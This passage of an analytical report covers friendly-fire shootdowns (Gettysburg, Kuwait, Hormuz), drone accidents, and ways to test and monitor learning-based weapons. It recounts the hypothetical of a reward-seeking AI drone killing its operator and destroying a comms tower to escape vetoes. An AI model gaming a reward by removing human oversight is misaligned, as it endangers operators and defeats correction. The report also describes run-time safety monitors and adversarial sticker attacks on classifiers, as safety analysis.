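Gettysburg's crew then identified at least one of the unknown tracks as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Marine Corps Times and TWZ don't explain who made that change or whether the ship's Aegis combat system suggested it, so it is unclear whether a computer misclassified the jet, as the Patriot's did in 2003, or people misidentified it themselves.

A jet coming in to land descends towards the carrier like an attacking missile, but it usually flies much more slowly than a cruise missile. According to The Washington Times, investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

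The investigation treats the launch as Hodges's decision, so Gettysburg did not fire on its own. The ship fired a Standard Missile-2 (SM-2) at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets. The jet's two crew members saw the launch and assumed the ship was aiming at a drone, until the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected, and the pilot heard the missile explode as he looked up at his open parachute.

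About a minute later, the crew of another F/A-18, who had just watched the first explosion, saw a second SM-2 turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile's motor burned out before it reached them. It passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

### Five minutes without an order

At 11:25, about the time of the attack, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks", which correctly indicated friendly forces, where the supposed cruise missile was. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

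The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to "break engage", "hold fire" or "cease fire" for almost five minutes after the first report. In American air defence, "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue. Under "hold fire", the crew must also destroy those missiles if it can. "Break engage" applies to one target.

An immediate order might not have saved the tanker, since its crew recognised the danger very shortly before impact. It would have had a better chance of protecting the other jet, because Gettysburg launched the second missile about a minute after the first. Task & Purpose reported that the investigation found the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped that shot.

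TWZ also reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. That is consistent with the five-minute delay if the calls came from pilots or others who could warn the ship but not command it. A safeguard that requires a senior officer's order is too slow when the next launch is a minute away. Letting anyone who recognises a friendly aircraft halt firing would be faster, but a mistaken halt during a real attack could lead to the loss of a ship.

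### What the Navy published and what it fixed

The investigation called Hodges's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" but added that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Hodges had lost command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to question more and support the crews better.

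U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The summary does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, so anyone who reads only the summary would think human error alone caused the shootdown.

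The Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, along with the names of those responsible and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against the operators involved, but that he felt no obligation to publish the results. Withholding names protects individuals and may make witnesses more candid, but redacting conclusions does more harm because outsiders can't check whether the Navy's corrections match the causes it found.

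The aviators also had doubts about those corrections. Their private accounts of the ejection reached social media, and investigators found that the aviators were upset because they saw no action to prevent another shootdown.

Navy officials said in December 2025 that they had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The software problem affecting IFF extended beyond Gettysburg and beyond cruisers, and one officer described it as "across the board". The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. These figures are weak evidence that the problems are fixed. Better evidence would be how often friendly replies now fail to match their tracks on a ship at sea, and how often crews notice.

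### Which earlier recommendations were in place

Investigators had recommended protections against most of these problems after the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. The US Navy had no duty to follow the advice that went to the Army or the Royal Air Force, but the Gettysburg case shows how the same ideas worked on a ship.

| Earlier recommendation | What the Navy had by 2024 | What happened on Gettysburg |
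|---|---|---|
| Make encrypted IFF reliable | Mode 5 | Replies sometimes did not appear or match the right track |
| Share tracks between units | Link 16 and CEC | Link 16 dropped out, and IFF did not match CEC |
| Alert crews to every IFF failure | No such alert appears in accounts of the case | The new shift did not know about the fault |
| Train crews on confusing situations | Courses on decisions under stress | The cruiser had little practice with Truman's aircraft |

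The Navy had followed the equipment recommendations to the extent that Gettysburg had the newer systems. The ship had the connections that the isolated Patriot battery lacked in 2003, but its crew could not depend on them.

Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This left the crew in some ways worse off than one without the equipment, because people who know they have no data link will look for another way to check. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already calls for clear feedback on a system's status. On Gettysburg, that would have meant a visible warning that a contact might be marked "unknown" only because the ship could not read a friendly reply. The crew could then have asked Truman to account for its jets before firing.

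Training failed much as it had in 1988, when Vincennes deployed without two planned exercises. Gettysburg trained only briefly with its group, then spent most of the weeks before the shootdown away from it. Classroom courses on stress can't replace practice in bringing a carrier's aircraft back through a cruiser's missile defences when the data link is down.

As on Vincennes, people also failed to challenge a mistaken report. The Maritime Executive reports that the Gettysburg investigation found fault "up and down" the chain of command, among people who did not recognise problems or speak up about them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that missing altitude information, the display problem on Vincennes, played a part.

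### Kuwait, 2 March 2026

Three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones, but it did not name the weapon.

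The evidence points more strongly to a piloted fighter than to a Patriot missile system, which Kuwait also operates. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three...*, relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed sources, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Early speculation focused on the Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called a Patriot missile the generally accepted cause and used the case to warn about AI.

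A video that emerged a few days later supports this. It appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, although nobody has confirmed that it is authentic. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, thinks the weapon was probably a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. All six aviators survived, which also fits the Sidewinder's small warhead but doesn't rule out a larger missile.

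If the weapon was a Sidewinder, a person fired it. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the jet's radar can lock on to a target almost at once and point the missile at it, but the missile launches only when the pilot pulls the trigger. He could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. He suggested that a ground controller might have wrongly directed the pilot to the F-15Es, though he found even that barely plausible.

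Janes reported that Iranian pilots later claimed their own raid had confused the Kuwaitis. It also described the single-fighter account as uncorroborated. In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, Valduga reported in September 2026 that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's updated list, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, cites only CENTCOM for the three jets.

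No published finding attributes the shootdowns to an automated weapon. Until one does, the case is poor evidence about the Patriot's software or AI, and it doesn't establish whether the identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed, a controller made a mistake, or the pilot ignored a correct identification.

### Strait of Hormuz, 4 December 2026

Even less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December. Two days later, CENTCOM said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on commercial ships and American forces around the strait.

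An unnamed US official confirmed to Toropin of the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the F-16. Slayton wrote in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet before it crashed. The pilot survived, and an uncrewed boat reportedly carried them to safety.

Neither article says what the other aircraft was, whether it had a pilot on board, or what weapon it used. "Targeting" could mean that a person chose the F-16, that a computer suggested it, or that a missile fired at an Iranian drone homed in on the jet instead. The military's full investigation was still under way on 6 December, and nothing published by then showed that automation had contributed.

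## Accidents and test methods with learning-based systems, 2023–2026

Most of the weapons described so far followed rules written by engineers, but nobody can find a learning-based system's rules by reading its code. A drone described as "autonomous" may be either kind, because ordinary code can also steer a craft, hold its altitude and pass commands to it. Uncrewed craft crashed repeatedly between 2023 and 2026, and one killed two soldiers, but no published finding attributes any of the accidents below to learned software.

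### The drone that killed its simulated operator

In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference of the Royal Aeronautical Society in Britain about a simulated AI drone that scored points for destroying targets. He said the drone killed its operator for getting in the way. According to his account, when its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes this version and reports that Hamilton misspoke and that the drone had not killed an operator.

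No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traced the story to the society's report of the conference. On 2 June, the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone added the correction to its article, but the original story had already spread widely.

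The thought experiment describes a real difficulty with systems that learn by trial and error to raise a score. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten targets and the operator vetoes four of them. Obeying earns 60 points, while killing the operator and attacking every target earns 100. If the penalty for killing the operator were less than 40 points, killing the operator would still score higher than obeying. A larger penalty would remove that advantage, but it would not apply to destroying the communications tower that relays the vetoes.

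The story also makes sense only if the drone may fire when it receives no message, as in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the drone needs approval to fire, so destroying the tower would cut its link and prevent it from scoring any points.

### Drone boats off California, 2025

In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a ship off California. More than a dozen rejected their commands and idled as a fail-safe, which made them a hazard to other vessels. Personnel were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. The boats relied on Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice. The blog post *"Fake It till You Make It," Huh?* (2025) quotes this account from the Wall Street Journal.

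The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors disagreed in a follow-up report, warning of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing another drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" and halted the activity for a safety review, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. Either way, physically disconnecting the engine before the tow would have kept the command from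 moving the boat.

In July, one drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat struck its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

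A source with direct knowledge of the June and July accidents told Jeans, a Reuters reporter, that a combination of software failures and human error caused both. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. Such breakdowns can happen without any learned component, because two ordinary programs can each meet their specifications and still be built on different assumptions about what a message means or which program has control.

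After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

Idling is a sensible fail-safe for a boat alone on open water, but an idling boat is an obstacle to any boat following it. It isn't clear from the accounts of the collision whether the second boat had a sensor that should have detected the first.

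In August, an outage of the Starlink satellite network left about two dozen drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Navy documents seen by Reuters (2026). The following summer, BlackSea's boat, the GARC, took part in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

### Anduril's test failures

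Lattice was only one of the Anduril products that had trouble. The company's other reported failures include aircraft, an engine and a fire.

| When | System | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | Altius attack drones in Ukraine | Some crashed or missed, and one security service stopped using them | Jamming was among the problems |
| January 2025 | Ghost X uncrewed helicopter | Fell out of control during US Army training in Germany | None given |
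| Summer 2025 | Fury uncrewed fighter | Engine damage in a ground test | Mechanical |
| August 2025 | Anvil, which intercepts drones | A test started a 22-acre fire in Oregon | None given |
| November 2025 | Altius, in US Air Force tests | One fell 2.4 kilometres, and another spiralled down | None given |

The details of the Altius and Ghost X crashes come from Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The accounts don't mention injuries or whether learned software was running. The only cause the table gives for a test failure is mechanical.

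An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that test failures were a natural and intentional part of development. She said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Chief executive Brian Schimpf told Semafor that bad publicity happens "when you disrupt an industry".

The spokesperson has a point, since a drone that crashes on an empty range can expose a fault without hurting anyone. But the argument holds only if the range really is empty and the weapon's buyers learn what went wrong. The four sailors thought the second condition had not been met, since their report also accused Anduril of misguiding the Navy.

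### The V-BAT and the YFQ-42A

It is unclear whether the V-BAT, a vertical take-off drone made by the American company Shield AI, meets either condition. In April 2024, its propeller partly severed three fingers of a US sailor who was helping it land. DroneXL (2026) reports that the company then added new landing gear and warning stickers and changed the drone so that nobody had to help it launch or land. On 12 May 2026, during an exercise on a boat off Texas, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third.

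Shield AI told Reuters (2026) that the product had no defect and that someone had violated safety procedures, but it did not say how. Romania's defence ministry thought it was too early to assign fault. Stickers are a weak safeguard in any case, because they protect only people who read and obey them.

Reuters also found that crashes had destroyed more than 50 of the roughly 200 V-BATs in the company's own fleet in 18 months. Shield AI didn't comment on those crashes, but said customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025 and the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. If the 18,000 hours include test flights, the company lost at least one drone for every 360 hours flown during those 18 months.

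In July 2025, a test of the V-BAT drone's new ability to detect and avoid other aircraft came close to killing people. Two employees flew a Cessna near the drone, with the young son of one of them on board. The drone did not detect the plane, and they had to steer away. Reuters doesn't say whether the detector had learned from data. The test was badly designed, because the Cessna could have flown at a safe vertical distance from the drone while engineers checked whether the drone detected it.

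A former product manager, Jacob Miller, alleges that Shield AI altered its mishap reports and told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. The company says his claims lack merit. If the second allegation is true, the flight gave the Greek military no evidence about the autonomy it was considering buying.

The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter prototype, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot can use these figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces, so wrong figures can make the movements too large or too small. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was new and designed for this aircraft (*General Atomics President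 Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Neither account suggests that the autopilot had learned from data.

The aircraft flew again on 21 May with corrected software. An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that the response supported the service's policy of accepting more risk in testing to reduce risk in operations. That assessment seems fair, at least for this crash.

### The Bat drone, September 2026

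Two reservists died on 24 September 2026 at an Israeli post near Beit Hanoun in northern Gaza. They had launched one attack drone successfully, but the next, a type called the Bat, crashed inside the post and exploded when they approached it (Ben Kimon, 2026, *2 IDF reservists killed after drone malfunctions, explodes in Gaza*). *They tried to move it to safety* (Israel National News, 2026) adds that they had switched off the drone's remote control and were moving it away from other troops.

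The Israeli military suspended use of its attack drones until at least 4 October. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *IDF extends attack-drone freeze after explosion killed two reservists* that military investigators were looking for a technical fault and thought interference by Hamas unlikely.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures*, citing the Israeli broadcaster N12, reports at least seven earlier cases in which a Bat failed to detonate and three more in 2025 in which one exploded while soldiers examined it. An engineering unit had then told soldiers not to approach or move a fallen Bat and to call bomb disposal instead. It is unclear whether the two reservists knew of this instruction.

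That instruction is hard to follow when the drone is lying among other soldiers. A better safeguard would keep the warhead unarmed until the drone was a safe distance from its launch point. It would have to measure distance from the launcher rather than distance flown, because a drone that turned back could otherwise arm on its return, as the torpedo from USS Tang did. The press reports don't describe the Bat's fuze.

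### How a learned target recogniser fails

A typical learned recogniser turns an image or radar return into a list of numbers, combines them using millions of weights, and produces a score for each kind of object. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct labels over many examples, adjusting the weights each time to reduce the error. The training procedure does not specify which features distinguish a tank from other objects.

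The most basic problem is distribution shift, when a system meets conditions that differ from its training data. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people, using Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, they parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one came disguised as a fir tree.

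If the eight attempts were independent, the detector's miss rate against such tricks was at least 69 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some of the Marines used the same trick, so the attempts weren't fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker. A person watching would have noticed a moving box straight away, but the detector had learned what Marines looked like when walking and missed them when they moved differently.

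Much smaller shifts in the images can also reduce accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) reports that the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on a new test set for a standard collection of photographs, even though the new set followed the original method as closely as possible. A weapon's recogniser that scores well on its developer's own images could lose at least as much accuracy in a new theatre, where the dust, light and vehicles all differ.

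A recogniser can also learn the wrong cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes an image classifier that was good at finding horses but relied on a photographer's text tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. A military recogniser could make the same kind of mistake. If every picture of an enemy tank came from a desert range and every friendly one from a grassy base, it could tell them apart by the background alone, and test pictures from the same two places would not reveal the problem.

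The score offers less protection than it seems to. Many recognisers turn the gap *g* between the scores of two classes into a confidence of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*)).

A gap of 3 gives 95 percent confidence and a gap of 6 gives 99.8 percent. An unfamiliar object can have an unusually strong version of a heavily weighted feature, which widens the gap and raises the confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. A "fire only above 99 percent" rule would not prevent that error. The formula also divides 100 percent among the classes the designers chose, so an object that belongs to none of them still gets a label.

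An enemy can deliberately cause a classifier to make errors. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier classified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames filmed from a moving car. They could inspect the classifier while designing the stickers, which an enemy could normally do only after capturing or stealing a copy. Road signs are also easier to photograph than moving vehicles, so that success rate may not apply to weapons.

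Like the Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado, all these errors can happen without any part breaking, but the remedy is different. Engineers could narrow the Patriot's written criteria for an anti-radiation missile and read the new rule to see what it excluded. With a learned recogniser, they usually have to add data, retrain and test again.

### What a run of clean trials can show

Because engineers can't read a network's rules, evidence about it comes mostly from trials. Suppose a recogniser mislabels a friendly aircraft with probability *p* on each pass. The chance of *n* passes without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, of about

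*p* < 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. This is why testers would need about 60,000 tests without a failure to confirm an error rate as low as the Patriot's in 2003. Each failure raises the number of tests needed, even if it happened by chance.

| Failures during the test | Upper bound on the rate | Passes needed to show less than 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
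| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 126,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 155,000 |

At 50 passes a day, 60,000 passes would take 1,200 days, or more than three years. The calculation also assumes that the passes are independent and resemble those in war. But passes on the same day share weather, equipment and settings. In the extreme case where all of a day's passes would succeed or fail together, the 60,000 passes would count as only 1,200 trials, and the bound would be 1 in 400.

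The Starlink outage cut off about two dozen boats at once, but it was a single failure of the network they all shared. For the same reason, a day in which two dozen boats run smoothly does not amount to two dozen separate tests of the link.

### Covering the operating conditions

To create the conditions that cause rare errors, testers start by listing the factors that could matter and the values each could take. An air defence test might have four factors: the aircraft's flight path, the state of its transponder, the state of the battery's data link and the amount of other air traffic. If each factor has three values, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

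A well-chosen set of nine trials can include every pair of values at least once, which makes it an efficient way to find faults that need two conditions together. But it covers only a third of the possible combinations of three values, and the loss of the Tornado needed at least three conditions: a descent that looked like a missile's, a silent transponder and a battery without its data link. The nine trials would have had a one-in-three chance of including that combination, while the full 81 would have included it.

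The difficult step in testing learned recognisers is listing the conditions to test. Nobody designing the DARPA test would have included "inside a cardboard box" as a way to approach a robot. Coverage can only be measured against conditions that someone has thought of, so a report of "100 percent coverage" reflects the quality of the list as much as that of the weapon.

### Simulated trials

A computer can run a million simulated passes overnight, including ones too dangerous to fly, but they count as evidence only where the simulator matches reality. For instance, if a simulator had taken the YFQ-42A's weight and centre of gravity from the same faulty calculation as the autopilot, the simulated take-off would have gone normally.

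To check a simulator, testers recreate live trials in it and compare the results. The 3/*n* bound also applies to this comparison. If 100 live passes and their simulated copies all produce the same labels, up to 3 percent of passes could still get different labels in reality than in simulation, which is 600 times the error rate testers would be trying to rule out.

Suppose a fraction *m* of real passes involve conditions that the simulator leaves out. If the failure rate is *p*₁ in the simulated conditions and *p*₂ in the missing ones, the overall rate is

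(1 − *m*)*p*₁ + *mp*₂.

A million simulated passes without a failure put *p*₁ below 3 in a million. But if nobody has tested the missing conditions, *p*₂ could be anything, so with *m* at 1 percent, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 100. Another million simulations would barely lower that limit.

Bringing the bound down to 1 in 20,000 would take about 640 clean live passes in the missing conditions, far fewer than 60,000. (The two bounds each hold with 95 percent confidence, so the combined one holds with at least 90 percent.) Live tests are therefore most useful where the simulator is weakest. But the smaller number is enough only if the simulator is right about the other 99 percent of passes. No practical number of live comparisons could establish that to 1 in 20,000, so simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare.

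### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, a separate team tries to make the system fail, as the eight Marines did. The team might change a vehicle's outline, jam a sensor or have a computer search simulated scenes for small changes that change how the system labels an object. The team should include people who did not build the system, because developers tend to try the tricks they have already defended against.

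The results can't be converted into a failure rate, because an enemy who finds one trick that works will use it every time. A recogniser that resists 99 tricks out of 100 may still fail constantly in combat. If the team trying to fool the recogniser finds no trick that works, that mainly shows how hard it tried with the time and access it had. Testers should therefore report that time and access along with the outcome, and give the team at least as much access as an enemy could gain by capturing a weapon.

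### What survives retraining

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. When engineers change a single written rule, they can often trace which functions use it and retest those. Retraining can change millions of weights at once, so any of the model's answers may change. A new version that raises accuracy from 95 to 96 percent could have corrected errors in 3 percent of cases and introduced errors in another 2 percent. If the new errors involve friendly jets with dead transponders, the new version is more dangerous despite its higher overall accuracy.

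The earlier evidence still has some value because testers can measure how much has changed. In regression testing, they run the recordings from earlier trials through both versions and look for differences. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old one's by more than the share of cases on which the two disagree. With 60,000 recorded passes and disagreement on 1 percent, people would have to review 600. If the new version is right on all 600, it has handled the whole set without a mistake, and the bound of 1 in 20,000 on its failure rate still holds.

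This works only if the developers haven't trained or tuned the new version on those recordings. Each round of testing makes that harder to guarantee, because engineers fix the errors it reveals and so gradually tune the model to the test set. The Pentagon requires testers to keep a secret set, which slows this process, but they still need new recordings from time to time. Old recordings also become less useful when a new camera or radar is fitted, because the model then receives a different kind of data.

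Replay fails altogether when the learned part controls movement. A recogniser's answer doesn't change what the camera recorded, but a steering decision changes where the boat goes. If a new version steers left where the old one steered right, the rest of the recording shows a journey the boat would no longer make. Testers then need new trials, simulated or live, after every update. With monthly updates and 50 live passes a day, they would have about 1,500 passes per version, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 500. The need to repeat trials is one reason engineers are interested in run-time assurance, in which a separate safety monitor can stay the same when the learned part changes.

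## Which safeguards still work when a weapon's behaviour is learned

Safeguards that act outside a weapon's recognition and control software work best when that software is learned. A steel stop or an arming delay acts on the weapon itself, so it works whatever caused a command. Identification checks, human approval and testing depend more on what the learned component does, and learning can weaken all of them.

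### Stops, arming distances and boundaries

A physical stop blocks a barrel whether a broken gearbox, a programming mistake or a neural network turned it. People must know the dangerous directions in advance, but those directions are the same when the weapon's behaviour is learned. The stops that the South African gun at Lohatlha needed when a pin sheared would also restrain a gun aimed by a learned system.

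Mechanical stops might have to be stronger when a weapon's controller learned in simulation, because it may use any movement the simulator allowed, including full-speed swings that a gunner would avoid. Engineers should therefore design the stop to withstand the fastest swing the motor can produce and to cut the power on contact.

Arming distances also still work when a weapon's behaviour is learned, provided the fuze measures the weapon's distance from its launcher. The fuze on USS Tang's last torpedo instead measured how far the torpedo had travelled.

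A geographic limit, or geofence, keeps a weapon from flying or attacking outside a set area. It works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately, which an enemy can prevent by jamming satellite navigation. If the position could be wrong by 2 kilometres, engineers must move the boundary in by 2 kilometres on every side. A square 10 kilometres across then becomes 6 kilometres across, with 36 percent of the original area.

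None of these limits distinguish friend from enemy inside the permitted area. They work when commanders can keep their own people out of it, as on a firing range. Commanders can't do that around an air defence battery near a friendly air base, because friendly aircraft have to fly through the battery's area to land.

### Run-time assurance and the X-62A

Run-time assurance is the software counterpart of a physical stop. A simple monitor checks what a complex controller is about to do and takes over when the result would break a safety limit. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term route to certifying neural-network controllers, since engineers can't yet prove enough about the networks themselves. The industry standard ASTM F3269 gives recommendations for certifying such monitors.

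The idea is older than learned controllers. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which contains no machine learning, predicts when the jet is about to hit terrain, rolls its wings level and pulls up. To avoid annoying pilots, it waits until after a pilot would have acted.

The best-documented recent example is a monitor that flew on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight software. The monitor enforced limits on altitude, position and the g-forces on the pilot (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

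It isn't enough for such a monitor to check that the jet is inside its limits now. A jet 100 metres from a boundary and flying straight at it is still inside, but it can no longer turn in time. So the monitor keeps a backup manoeuvre ready and repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet started it immediately. Let *h* be the distance to the nearest limit, scaled so that a negative value means a violation, and let *k* be positive if the manoeuvre ends in a condition the jet can hold safely. The safety margin is then

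*H* = min(lowest *h* during the manoeuvre, *k* at its end).

While *H* is positive, an escape route exists. As it shrinks, the monitor mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup.

The pilot has full control when *λ* is 0 and none when it is 1. For altitude and position limits, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. At speed *V* and bank angle *β*, its radius is

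*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *β*).

A jet flying at 200 metres a second in a 60-degree bank has a turning radius of 2.4 kilometres, and the turn puts 2 g on the pilot. A 75-degree bank cuts the radius to 1.1 kilometres but raises the load to 3.9 g. A jet heading straight for a boundary must start turning at least one radius away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

In September 2024, a pilot made five flights over California and deliberately tried to break the limits. The monitor completed all 14 test points.

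| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Exceeded briefly, by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Held, with some bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence | Fixed boundary | Held, even when the pilot rolled towards it |

The overshoots in g happened because the aircraft's real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the simplified model. The mathematical guarantee covers only the model, so engineers have to add a margin for the difference. They can't rely on the 14 clean trials instead, because even if the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 19 percent at 95 percent confidence.

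In some tests, the jet also lost speed rapidly, and the monitor had no limit to prevent this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the jet's pitch and on its angle to the airflow. A monitor protects only against hazards that someone has listed. Singletary runs a company, 3Laws, that develops this technology for sale, so an independent test would be useful.

In those flights, the monitor supervised a person rather than an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a neural network trained by trial and error flying under a similar monitor, but only in a simulated X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) added a human safety pilot to a planned flight test of a neural network, and enough space between aircraft for that pilot to recover, so that the test would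 not depend on the monitor alone.

In April 2026, the Air Force put an AI agent in control of the X-62 VISTA aircraft. The agent used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of an airborne target over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. A parallel campaign, which The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) calls Have Remy, focused on safety protocols. ExecutiveGov reports that the aircraft followed AI commands without exceeding limits its users had set.

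That is an advance on the 2024 flights. But the AI could still intercept a friendly aircraft by mistake without breaking any limit on how its own aircraft flies.

### When the monitor gets bad data

A monitor's reliability depends on the quality of its information. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested two ways of keeping small drones apart when their satellite navigation was poor. Both used the same worst-case estimate of where the other aircraft might be. Overriding the learned controller's actions when they looked unsafe brought no measurable improvement, but feeding the estimate to the controller and letting it react cut near-collisions by 90 percent.

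The proposed explanation is that the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, and an override that looked only one step ahead interrupted that process. The X-62A monitor looks further ahead, so the result may not apply to it.

Correcting the controller's inputs also loses the appeal of run-time assurance, which is that an override still works if the learned controller behaves absurdly. A corrected input helps only if the controller responds sensibly to it. Designers could use both, with corrected inputs for routine conflicts and an independent override as the last resort.

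Monitors can also cover some firing decisions. A written rule could block any shot whose path crosses a reported friendly position, or reject the label "anti-radiation missile" for anything too slow to be one. Engineers can read and test such rules regardless of how the recogniser reached its answer. But the speed rule might let a slow enemy missile through, and the position rule can't protect a friendly aircraft that isn't reporting its position.

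### Identification that fails separately

Identification friend or foe (IFF) adds protection when it fails independently of the recogniser. A learned recogniser can lose that independence without anyone intending it. If the training data include IFF replies, and most of the aircraft that did not reply were hostile, the recogniser will learn to treat silence as a sign of an enemy. When a friendly aircraft fails to reply, the IFF check and the recogniser will then make the same mistake.

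Suppose a weapon fires only if an aircraft fails to reply and the recogniser also labels it hostile. Of 100,000 friendly flights, 2 percent don't reply and the recogniser wrongly labels 1 percent hostile. If the two failures are independent, they coincide on 20 flights. If all the recogniser's mistakes involve silent aircraft, they coincide on 1,000. The recogniser's accuracy is the same in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

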